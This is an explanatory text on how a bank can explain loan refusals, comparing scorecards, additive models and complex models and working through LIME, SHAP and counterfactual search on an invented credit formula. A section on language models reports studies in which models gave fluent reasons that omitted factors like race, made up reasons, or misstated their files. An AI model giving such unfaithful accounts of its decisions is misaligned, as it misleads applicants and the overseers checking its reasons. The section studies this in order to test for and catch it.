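The data clause favours a more complete letter, but a shorter one would make the comprehension target easier to meet. The bank can satisfy both if the decision uses only two inputs. If it uses 300, the bank could borrow SAP's idea of levels and put the reasons on the first page and the data on later pages. The comprehension test would then have to cover the whole letter, because a reader who stops after the first page won't see the wrong address in the data.

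Specific advice also helps people who want to cheat. Chazette and colleagues list gaming among the risks of explanation, along with loss of privacy and trade secrets. Once the applicant knows that 50 thousand would have been enough, she could write that on her next form. Inventing four years at an address would be much harder, because that figure comes from the credit bureau. A vaguer letter would also hurt honest applicants, so the bank would do better to ask for payslips. Asking for proof works only for facts the bank can verify at a reasonable cost. In fraud detection, where a precise explanation could show a criminal what to avoid, the bank may have to accept a less specific clause and rely more on human review.

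Rewording can't resolve some conflicts. If the model uses 300 inputs and the bank can't find a letter that is both accurate and understandable to 80 readers in 100, the bank can lower a target or change the model. Liao and colleagues expect that teams will sometimes change the model, and note that matching users' questions to techniques can lead a team to choose a simpler one. Changing the model costs far less before the bank has bought one.

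## Choosing a model whose decisions can be explained

A bank choosing a model has three kinds to consider. Staff can read an interpretable model directly. A complex model may predict better, but the bank needs software to explain its decisions afterwards. A large language model can process the whole application and generate both a decision and the reasons for it. A refused applicant might get much the same letter in all three cases, but the bank would have very different grounds for believing the reasons in it.

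| Kind of model | What the bank can tell a refused applicant | How staff can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | How many points each fact added or took away | Redo the sum |
| Complex, explained afterwards | An estimate of what counted most, and changes that would have led to approval | Run the model again to test the changes; test the estimate separately |
| Language model | A fluent reason, which may have had no effect on the decision | Change facts in the application and see whether the decision changes |

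### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

Lenders have long used scorecards, which give points for each characteristic of an applicant and add them up. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, describe a common way to set the points. An analyst divides each characteristic into bands and compares how common each band is among past customers who repaid and past customers who defaulted:

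weight of evidence = ln(share of repaying customers in the band ÷ share of defaulting customers in the band)

Suppose 10% of the customers who repaid had moved in the previous three years, compared with 20% of those who defaulted. The weight of evidence for a recent move is ln(0.10 ÷ 0.20), or about −0.69. Logistic regression, a statistical method, then finds a multiplier for each characteristic, allowing for the others, and the bank rescales the results into points. Staff can trace the points back to counts of the bank's own customers. A bank would need those counts to give the kind of justification Górski wants from lenders, but it can't use them to show that marking a customer down for moving is fair.

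A rule list is a short series of if-then statements that a program checks in order. Using such a list, a lender might refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year, approve anyone else who earns over 50,000, and refuse the rest. The reason for a refusal is the rule that applied. The drawback is the sharp cutoff, since this list treats an income of 49,900 the same as an income of zero.

An additive model gives each input a curve of its own:

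score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a starting value, x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, and each f turns one input into points. Each f can be a curve, so a model might give 5 points a year for the first six years at an address and no more after that. A well-known version from Microsoft Research, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), learns the curves from past cases and can add terms for selected pairs of inputs.

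The invented bank's formula is an additive model with one pair term, the 12-point deduction for a low income and a recent move. To explain a refusal, staff subtract the applicant's points on each term from those of the typical approved customer, which gives the gaps of 15 for income, 20 for the address and 12 for the pair. The calculation involves no estimation, and anyone who repeats it will get the same answer. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) presents such exact explanations of single predictions as a main attraction of the EBM.

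A bank that uses a readable model still needs its written rule about the reference group. Complex models need one too. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that changing the comparison can change the leading reason, even when the applicant's record and the model stay the same.

Readability also depends on size. Staff could inspect each part of an additive model with 300 curves and 200 pair terms, but nobody could keep the whole model in mind. A bank that asks a supplier for an interpretable model should therefore also say how many terms it will accept.

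### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She wanted organisations to use them in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare, instead of defending opaque models with post-hoc explanations.

She called it a myth that a model must be opaque to be accurate. She found that on structured data, such as tables of meaningful facts like income or age, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once the data is properly prepared. She had worked to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data and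 false assumptions about it, and the most accurate models they ended up with were simple. She also mocked a chart from the American defence research agency DARPA that showed accuracy falling as explainability rose. The chart had no units on its axes and was not based on data.

Rudin's second argument is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, the organisation could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person cannot tell. Even an explanation that predicts the model's output perfectly can be wrong about how the model produced it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple formula that included race, and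 concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

Complexity also leads to data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). According to Rudin, a list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicted rearrest equally well, and it would give staff far fewer chances to make a mistake. COMPAS also does not account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to.

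She concedes that market incentives work against interpretable models. A supplier that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell three rules that any customer could copy, and she sees policy as the only solution.

Her claim that explanations must be wrong applies to an explanation that stands in for the whole model. It partly applies to a letter's list of main reasons, because software usually has to estimate their order. It doesn't apply when the letter states a change that would have altered the decision and staff have tested that change on the model.

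Her argument about accuracy has exceptions too. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models do worse on data dominated by high-order interactions, which are effects that appear only when three or more facts occur together. For example, a recent move might signal risk only for self-employed applicants with a new business. An EBM with pair terms could miss that. Rudin, who has worked on many high-stakes applications, said she had never met one that required a complete black box. That is useful evidence, but a bank needs to know whether it holds for its own applicants.

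### Measured differences in accuracy

Researchers often compare models by AUC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen customer who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. A difference of 0.01 is one AUC point.

For years the standard evidence in lending favoured complex models. Kanziga and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many smaller models, consistently gained 3 to 5 points. In their own results, XGBoost, a popular tree-based program, also outperformed logistic regression. But Krishnamoorthy (2026) compared XGBoost with an explainable boosting machine (EBM) in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* and found practically no difference.

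| Data | Interpretable model | Its AUC | XGBoost's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese borrowers, predicting default (Kanziga and colleagues) | Logistic regression | 0.719 | 0.775 |
| East African survey, predicting who has a bank account (Kanziga and colleagues) | Logistic regression | 0.854 | 0.873 |
| Average over 40 datasets (Krishnamoorthy) | EBM | 0.919 | 0.917 |

On the Taiwanese data, XGBoost would put about 6 more pairs of customers in 100 in the right order than the scorecard. That is a substantial difference, but an ordinary scorecard has no terms for combinations of facts. The EBM does, so it might have closed part of the gap. Krishnamoorthy's average also has a weakness, because 16 of the 40 datasets were synthetic tests of how inputs interact. Still, he was promoting a different interpretable method, which the EBM beat, so he had no reason to favor the EBM.

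Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets, with 68,500 runs, and found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. A bank therefore doesn't always have to give up accuracy to use a model it can explain, though it sometimes might. One of the researchers, Mathias Kraus, helped develop one of the additive models that performed well.

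A bank can't just pick the top interpretable model from a published ranking. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. The EBM and one other method usually performed best at predicting quantities. For sorting cases into two classes, such as people who will and won't repay, they compared seven methods on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking. Some of the simplest models also took much longer to train, though a bank that trains a model once a year can probably accept that.

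*XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets using the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, XGBoost scored 0.974, a decision tree 0.932 and logistic regression only 0.358. Decision trees and logistic regression are both readable, so a bank that tried only logistic regression could badly overestimate how much performance it would lose by choosing a readable model. The better of the two readable models scored within 0.05 of XGBoost on five datasets, and the gap was about 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two.

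Medicine has a tradition of scores that a doctor can add up by hand. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) presents compact point scores that came close to XGBoost on many tasks, even though the researchers tuned XGBoost and left their own method's settings fixed. The newest complex model is also not always the most accurate. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost scored 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.792 on eICU, two collections of intensive-care records. TabPFN-3, a much newer neural network, scored 0.792 and 0.759.

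*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data, and TabPFN-3 and a similar model had the best average results. The gains were largest with few past cases or few defaults, so a lender with a new product might benefit most. But such a model is unusually hard to explain. Its developers train it beforehand, mostly on artificial tables. The bank then supplies its past customers' records along with the new application, and the network predicts the outcome without further training. The applicant's score therefore depends on which other customers' records the bank supplied, as well as on her own.

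### When the gain is large enough

Before choosing a model, a bank can measure how much performance it would give up for readability. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving gradually through additive models to more complex ones, and measuring what each step adds. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues likewise want developers to justify complexity by its performance. Before seeing the results, the bank should write down the smallest gain that would justify a more complex model, because after months of work on one, almost any improvement will look worthwhile.

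The bank can't convert AUC points directly into money, so it has to estimate the savings from its own figures. Suppose it makes 15,000 loans a year, and a complex model would cut the share that default from 4.0% to 3.7%. That is 45 fewer defaults. If each costs 5,000 euros, the bank saves 225,000 euros a year. From this it has to subtract the cost of explanation software, of people who check its output, and of mistakes in the letters. If the software names the wrong main reason for one refused applicant in 20, and the bank refuses 5,000 people a year, 250 letters a year will be wrong.

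Accuracy matters to applicants too. If the scorecard would refuse someone who would repay, and the complex model would accept her, she would surely prefer the loan to a well-explained refusal. This is the best argument for a complex model. To make it honestly, a bank has to estimate how many such applicants there are, which is difficult because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

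Some lenders may prefer a compromise. Kanziga and colleagues let a scorecard make a first estimate and a tree-based model correct it. On the Taiwanese data this hybrid matched XGBoost, with an AUC of 0.776. They then worked out how much of each prediction came from the readable part:

readable share = scorecard's estimate ÷ (scorecard's estimate + size of the correction)

Predictions counted as fully interpretable at 90% or more and as opaque below 70%. In the East African data, opaque predictions were 18 percentage points more common for rural than for urban people, and 32 points more common for people with no more than primary schooling than for those with more. A lender using such a model would give its weakest explanations to the people who may find it hardest to challenge a refusal.

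Some of that gap may come from the formula. A correction of 0.05 leaves a readable share of 95% when the scorecard's estimate is 0.90, but only 67% when the estimate is 0.10. The scorecard estimated the chance that a person had a bank account. That chance is probably lower for rural people, so the formula would count more of their predictions as opaque even if the corrections were the same size. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the size of the estimate and suggest a different scale for future work.

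### What 300 bank executives would trade

*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 63% of surveyed banking executives were willing to use a model with little or no transparency if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. FT Longitude, the research arm of the *Financial Times*, surveyed 300 executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*. The software companies SAS and Microsoft sponsored the survey.

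The question assumes that the black box performs better but doesn't say by how much. An executive could honestly answer yes and later find that an EBM does just as well on the bank's own loan records. Returns and liquidity also matter in a bank's treasury, where there is no applicant to write to. So although the 63% is good evidence of executives' attitudes, it is poor evidence of what banks would do with loan refusals.

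A survey by the accounting software company Sage seems to show the opposite. *As AI expands, finance leaders demand transparency* (Davison, 2026) reports that 71% of the finance leaders surveyed would reject a tool that was 99% accurate but couldn't explain its answers. Much of the difference may come from the questions asked. Finance leaders have to defend the tool's figures themselves, whereas a bank executive who accepts an opaque credit model isn't the person denied credit.

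Other answers in the FT Longitude survey are more worrying for applicants. EconoTimes reports that 10% of the executives said AI already made credit or risk decisions at their bank on its own and at scale, and 76% expected this within five years. But 92% said that at least one AI model at their bank ran outside the bank's formal governance, and a bank can't explain the decisions of a model it has lost track of. SAS and Microsoft sell software and services to banks, so they gain if banks worry about governance, but 92% is high enough to take seriously even if it is a large overestimate.

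### Why a language model's reason may be wrong

A large language model will give a reason for any decision in clear prose, but that reason may not be what caused the decision. The model produces text piece by piece, each time calculating what is likely to come next. If it writes "refuse" and then "because your income is too low", it calculates the second phrase as a likely continuation of everything before it, including the word "refuse", without looking up what caused the refusal. Low income is a very common reason for refusing a loan, so the phrase would be likely whether or not income affected the decision.

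The bank could have the model write out its reasoning before the decision. This helps somewhat, because the decision can then depend on the reasoning. But the decision can also depend directly on anything else in the application, and in some experiments the written reasoning left out something that influenced the answer.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls a reason incomplete if it omits something that affected the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. In the paper's example, a highly intelligent and compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and is good at solving problems apply for a job as a nurse. The model gives the man 26% and the woman 74%. Suppose it cites her problem-solving as the reason. That explanation is incomplete if her sex also raised her figure, and unsound if her figure would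 have been the same without the problem-solving.

A bank can test whether the reason it gave for a decision is complete without looking inside the model. The standard method is to record the decision and the reason, change one fact in the application, and run the model again. If the decision changes and the original reason didn't mention that fact, the reason was incomplete. The bank can also change a fact that the reason did mention. If the refusal letter cites the applicant's income, staff can raise the income in the application to a level that should satisfy the model. If the model still rejects the application, income was at most part of the reason.

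### What the tests have found

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example that resembles a lending decision. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. It answered yes for a white executive manager who had never married, and gave her occupation as the dominant factor. When the researchers changed her race to Black and her marital status to divorced but kept her occupation the same, the model answered no. Its explanation for the first answer had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so a reader who trusted it would have expected another yes.

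The researchers changed both facts together, so the example can't show which one mattered. They also chose it as a highly misleading case, and their paper's main conclusion is that such explanations do help people predict a model's behaviour. That conclusion should not reassure a lender much, because explanations that are informative on average can still conceal discrimination in a particular refusal.

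Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the opposite failure. He gave six small open models quiz questions about films and people. Each model chose one candidate and named what a rejected one was missing. These candidates were not job applicants, but people who are refused jobs or benefits are given the same kind of reason, that their file lacks something. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. In a separate run, he added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length to check whether any extra text would change the choice.

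One model's stated reason for rejecting a 1921 film, for instance, was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. Adding a sentence about it led the model to choose that film, while adding an irrelevant sentence made no difference, so in this case the stated reason was genuine.

The results were mixed. In 387 cases with three of the models and four candidates per question, when only one of the two added sentences changed the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. With the other three models, or with six candidates per question, the effect was not statistically significant. Many of the reasons also failed a much simpler check. In an earlier pilot, about 32% of the specific rejections listed something as missing that was in the profile. This is like a benefits office refusing someone for lack of proof of address when the proof is in her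 file.

Rastogi's models were far smaller than the best ones now on sale, so a bank shouldn't assume the same error rates. But it should note a measurement error he caught. In 17.1% of the responses he could check, one rule in his program recorded a model's choice as the option the model had just rejected. If he had missed this, he would have reported six significant results instead of four.

### Letting a language model draft the letter

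A bank can use a language model more cautiously by letting another model make the decision. The language model then only turns the result into prose, which the bank can check against that result. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested several language models in this role. They copied at least 90% of the input values correctly on every dataset, but were worse at stating whether a fact had counted for or against the person. In 86% of these errors, the text presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against her. When nothing in the material seemed to support a bad outcome, the language model made up a reason.

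An applicant to the invented bank has an income of 50 thousand and has lived at her address for one year. She scores 55 (50 + 5), and the bank refuses her. The typical approved customer earns 45 thousand, less than she does, so under the bank's rule only her time at her address explains her lower score. A drafted letter might well give both as reasons, because low income is a common reason for refusal. Invented reasons are probably most likely when a bank short of money raises its threshold and refuses people with nothing obvious against them.

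The quality of the letters may also differ between groups. On one set of employee records in the same study, the explanations were accurate for 31% of young employees' profiles and 68% of older employees'. Relabelling young employees as older made no real difference, so the gap came from the rest of their records. More expensive models generally made fewer mistakes, and none of the 19 disparities found occurred with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. Paying for a better model is an easy improvement, but the bank should still test it on its own letters. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two equally qualified candidates are rejected, but one receives courteous advice about leadership experience and the other a single curt sentence. A bank can check for such differences by having the model draft letters for the same file under different names.

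American law gives lenders little room for such errors. Lenders must give refused applicants reasons that "relate only to those factors actually scored", as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains, and may not leave out a principal reason. In 2022 the American consumer finance regulator confirmed that this also applies to complex algorithms. An explanation that invents a reason therefore breaks the rule, and one that omits a reason can break it too. Such explanations would cause similar trouble in the EU, where the CJEU requires companies to explain what they "actually applied".

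If the decision comes from a scorecard, a short program can catch most of these mistakes by comparing every figure in the draft with the stored record and checking that each fact given as a reason lowered the applicant's score relative to the reference customer. If there are only a few possible reasons, the bank hardly needs a language model and could use fixed sentences, as Huynh and colleagues did.

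The bank has much more work to do if the language model makes the decision itself. It has no list of points to compare the letter with, so it would have to test the stated reason by changing the application and running the model again. It would also have to repeat each test several times, because many language models can give different answers to the same question. Testing six changed facts five times each takes 30 runs per refusal, or 150,000 a year for 5,000 refusals. A bigger problem than the computing time is that staff can test only the influences they think of, and a free-text application also contains the applicant's name, spelling and writing style. The bank could keep most of the convenience by having the language model extract the income and address from her documents, asking her to confirm both, and leaving the decision to the scorecard.

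## Producing reasons with interpretability software

A bank that uses a scorecard can find the reasons for a refusal by subtraction, but if its model combines hundreds of decision trees, it needs interpretability software. The three main methods are LIME, SHAP and a search for counterfactual explanations. LIME and SHAP produce feature attributions, one number per input. In their basic forms, all three methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. The software submits altered applications and infers the reasons from the scores.

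| Method | What staff supply | What the software computes | What it returns | Package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The model, the applicant's facts, a width for the neighbourhood, the number of inputs to report | A simple formula that imitates the model for similar people | A number for each reported input | lime |
| SHAP | The model, the applicant's facts, a reference group | Each input's average effect over all orders of adding the inputs | A starting score and a number for each input | shap |
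| Counterfactual search | The model, the applicant's facts, a target score, a measure of distance or cost, a list of inputs that may change | The nearest or cheapest change that reaches the target | One or more changed sets of facts | actionable-recourse, for linear models |

Readers can try all three by hand on the invented bank's formula. The score is income in thousands, plus 5 for each year at the address, minus 12 if income is below 35 and years at the address are below 3. The refused applicant scored 28 of the 60 points she needed.

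### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a model may be too complex to describe as a whole and still behave simply among people who closely resemble the applicant. The software works in five steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the application, each of which keeps some of her facts and replaces others.
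2. It runs the model on every copy and records the score.
3. It weights the copies, so that those most like her count most.
4. It selects the inputs that matter most, up to a number that staff have set.
5. It fits a simple formula to the weighted scores and returns the number that the formula attaches to each input.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that makes this total as small as possible:

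Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

f is the model, x is the applicant and z is an altered copy. D measures how far the copy is from the applicant, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues used only to rule out formulas with too many inputs.

With two facts, only four copies are possible. Suppose the replacement values come from the bank's average applicant, who has an income of 40 thousand and three years at one address. Suppose also that each replaced fact halves a copy's weight.

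| Copy | Income | Years | Model's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own facts | 30 | 2 | 28 | 1 |
| Years replaced | 30 | 3 | 45 | ½ |
| Income replaced | 40 | 2 | 50 | ½ |
| Both replaced | 40 | 3 | 55 | ¼ |

The best-fitting formula starts at 60.3, then subtracts 18 for her income and 13 for her years. That gives 29.3, but her actual score is 28. The two differ because a plain sum can't include a deduction that depends on both facts at once.

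The numbers also depend on how narrowly staff define the neighbourhood. If all four copies count equally, LIME returns −16 for income and −11 for years. If each replaced fact cuts a copy's weight to a tenth, it returns about −21 and −16. Income comes first every time here, but with 300 inputs whose scores are close together, the order could easily change. Lundberg and Lee (2017) object in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb. No single neighbourhood width is correct for loans, so a bank that keeps the default has let a programmer decide which people count as similar to its customer.

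LIME has been most convincing as a tool for developers. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program had classified one post by words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The developers could see from this that they needed better data, which they could not have learned from the accuracy figure.

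A refusal letter is a harder test, because the applicant may be far from approval. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, developed a method for the American bank Wells Fargo. They rejected LIME for such cases because a formula that fits near the applicant may not fit near the people who were accepted. If LIME made copies only with incomes of 28 to 32 thousand and less than three years at the address, the 12-point deduction would apply to every copy. LIME would then include the deduction in the starting value and attribute none of it to income or years at the address.

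### SHAP

SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", is based on a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is already playing. Lundberg and Lee treat the inputs as the players and the score as the winnings.

The software starts from a reference person and replaces that person's facts with the applicant's, one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each input. The formula for input i, with M inputs in all, is:

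φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

S is a set of inputs that already have the applicant's values, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the resulting score. The sum covers every set S that leaves out input i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

With two inputs, the software needs four scores. The table gives them for two references. The first is the average applicant, as before, and the second is the average accepted applicant across all the bank's loans, who has an income of 42 thousand and six years at one address.

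| Income taken from | Years taken from | Score, using the average applicant (40, 3) | Score, using the average accepted applicant (42, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference person | Reference person | 55 | 72 |
| Refused applicant | Reference person | 45 | 60 |
| Reference person | Refused applicant | 50 | 52 |
| Refused applicant | Refused applicant | 28 | 28 |

Starting from the average applicant, changing income first lowers the score by 10 (55 to 45), and then changing years lowers it by 17 (45 to 28). In the other order, changing years lowers it by 5 (55 to 50), and then changing income lowers it by 22 (50 to 28).

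- Income: (−10 − 22) ÷ 2 = −16
- Years: (−17 − 5) ÷ 2 = −11

Compared with the average accepted applicant, income lowers the score by 12 if it changes first and by 24 if it changes second. Years lower it by 20 if they change first and by 32 if they change second.

- Income: (−12 − 24) ÷ 2 = −18
- Years: (−20 − 32) ÷ 2 = −26

The leading reason has changed from income to years at the address, though the bank has the same model and the same applicant.

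In both cases, each input accounts for half of the 12-point deduction. The invented bank's written requirement was already to split shared deductions equally, which is equivalent to using the Shapley value when there are two inputs. Nair and colleagues also derived this rule from first principles, by averaging an input's effect when the other input has the refused applicant's value and its effect when the other input has the accepted applicant's value.

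Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only SHAP has three properties: the total matches the model's output exactly, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME lacks the first property, since its total of 29.3 doesn't match the model's output. They also showed that LIME's fitting procedure yields Shapley values if it uses different weights, which force the simple formula to pass exactly through the applicant and the reference. This version, called Kernel SHAP, gives −16 and −11 for the four copies above.

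The proof is a good reason to prefer SHAP's arithmetic to LIME's, but it assumes that the reference has already been chosen. The bank's two answers both add up exactly, to −27 and −44, but have different main reasons.

The practical obstacle is the amount of computation. A model with ten inputs needs 1,024 scores for each reference person, and one with 300 would need more scores than there are atoms in the observable universe. Software therefore samples some of the combinations or uses shortcuts that work for one kind of model. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists LinearSHAP for linear models, TreeSHAP for models built from trees and DeepSHAP for neural networks. The open-source shap package returns one number per input for each person, along with the starting score. It does not return a written explanation or advice on which reference to use.

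### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

The choice of reference can affect more than the order of the reasons. The table adds three other comparisons that a programmer might plausibly choose, assuming the bank's form accepts incomes up to 100 thousand and up to ten years at an address.

| Compared with | Income and years | Score | Attribution to income | Attribution to years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
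| A blank form | 0 and 0 | −12 | +30 | +10 |
| The average applicant | 40 and 3 | 55 | −16 | −11 |
| Someone who only just passed | 40 and 4 | 60 | −16 | −16 |
| The average accepted applicant | 42 and 6 | 72 | −18 | −26 |
| The highest values on the form | 100 and 10 | 150 | −76 | −46 |

If the software compared her with a blank form, both of her facts would count in her favour, so it would have no reason to give for the refusal. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against all-zero references because zero can have an arbitrary meaning. Analysts in lending have long used the highest values as the reference, generating reasons by counting how many points an applicant lost relative to the maximum. This favours whichever input has the widest range of points. Nair and colleagues say it is common practice to set the reference at or near the maximum, but suggest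 that a middle value such as the median would be more reasonable.

Customers who only just passed seem the fairest choice for comparison, and the explanation depends on which of them is used. A customer with an income of 50 thousand and two years at one address also scores exactly 60, and against him the entire gap of 32 points is due to income. Against a customer with 30 thousand and six years, who also scores 60, the entire gap is due to years at one address.

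*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* used simulated credit records to measure how often the choice of comparison group changes the leading reason for a refusal. It first compared each refused applicant with 50 people drawn at random from those who had narrowly passed, then with the 50 narrow passes whom the model treated most like the applicant. The leading reason changed for 32% of refusals. Because the records were simulated, the researchers knew the true risk formula and could also measure the effect of the model's errors. With the same comparison group, the model and the true formula gave the same leading reason for 93.2% of applicants. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group affected the reasons more than the model's errors did.

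One simulated applicant had recently fallen 90 days behind on an account and was using 53% of her credit card limit. When she was compared with the random group, her late payment added 1.87 to the gap in estimated risk, and other facts brought the total gap down to 1.76. Her card use counted very slightly in her favour. Everyone in the second group had also paid late at some time, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. When she was compared with them, card use became the main reason, at 1.14, and late payment fell to 0.61. The researchers picked her because her reasons changed by an unusually large amount.

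According to the same paper, the official interpretations of Regulation B, the American rule on credit refusals, permit comparisons with applicants at or just above the passing score or with all applicants. The software can calculate either, so an American lender would still have to choose between them.

*The Explanation Game* (2019) has the most useful advice, which is to start from the question the explanation should answer. "Why did I score lower than most people who apply?" requires a comparison with the average applicant, while "Why did they get the loan when I didn't?" requires a comparison with people who were accepted. A refused applicant is much more likely to be asking the second question. The bank's risk department might well ask the first, so the bank could use a different reference there from the one in the letters without contradicting itself. The bank should not accept whichever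 group the developers happened to load, which is often a sample of the model's training data.

Comparing an applicant with a group also requires a smaller technical choice. The software can compare her with the group's average, or compare her with each member and then average the results. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) recommends the second method. Suppose the group consists of two people, one with an income of 50 thousand and five years at an address, the other with 30 thousand and one year. Their average is 40 thousand and three years, as in the earlier example, which gave −16 and −11. Comparing her with each person gives −26 and −21 against the first, and 0 and +5 against the second, for an average of −13 and −8. The results differ because the deduction applies to one of the two people but not to their average. A tester who recalculates the letters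 needs to know which method the bank used.

### Inputs that move together

When the software replaces one fact at a time, it can produce impossible combinations of facts. A credit file might contain a card balance, a card limit and the share of the limit in use. That share is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing only the balance makes the figures inconsistent, and the model was not trained on such files. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* avoids this by replacing all three figures together.

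Looser connections are harder to handle. Suppose the bank's records include the length of each customer's electricity contract, which always matches the time at the address, and the model ignores it. Counting only the basic 5 points for each year at the address, the applicant, with two years, is 5 points behind the average applicant, with three.

- The "marginal" method fills in missing facts without regard to the ones it already has. It attributes −5 to the address and 0 to the electricity contract.
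- The "conditional" method fills them in from people who share the known facts. Once it knows the length of the contract, it can infer her time at the address, so it attributes −2.5 to each.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes a similar case where an input the model does not use receives as much credit as one it does. A letter that gave the electricity contract as the reason would be wrong about how the bank decided. The conditional method makes more sense for an auditor who wants to know whether the score varies with something that is not an input to the model, such as ethnicity.

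A bank can easily get the wrong version without noticing. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, and Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP is also conditional. But that version depends on how facts go together in the population, which is usually unknown and has to be estimated. To simplify the computation, Lundberg and Lee allow the software to assume that the inputs are independent, which gives the marginal version. Two suppliers can therefore both truthfully say they use SHAP and still give an applicant different reasons. For letters, a bank should specify the marginal version and have the software replace facts together wherever one determines another.

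### Searching for a change that would have led to approval

A counterfactual search skips the question of blame. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have got them the loan. The software holds the model fixed and adjusts the person's facts until the score reaches a target, while keeping the change as small as it can. It looks for the changed facts x′ that minimise:

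λ × (f(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from the applicant's real facts. The software raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. Starting from different random points can produce different answers. Wachter and colleagues regard this as useful because several options may help a person more than a single option would.

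The refused applicant would reach exactly 60 with an income of 50 thousand or with six years at her address. A third option is an income of 40 thousand and four years (40 + 20). To rank the three, the software has to compare thousands of euros with years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that fact typically varies between people:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation. The software takes the middle value of a fact, measures how far each customer's value is from it, and takes the middle value of those differences. Suppose the MAD for income is 10 thousand. The table shows the distances for three possible MADs in years, and then for a version that squares the scaled changes before adding them.

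| Change | Deviation of 1 year | Deviation of 2 years | Deviation of 4 years | Deviation of 2 years, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 50 thousand | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Six years | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Income of 40 thousand, four years | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

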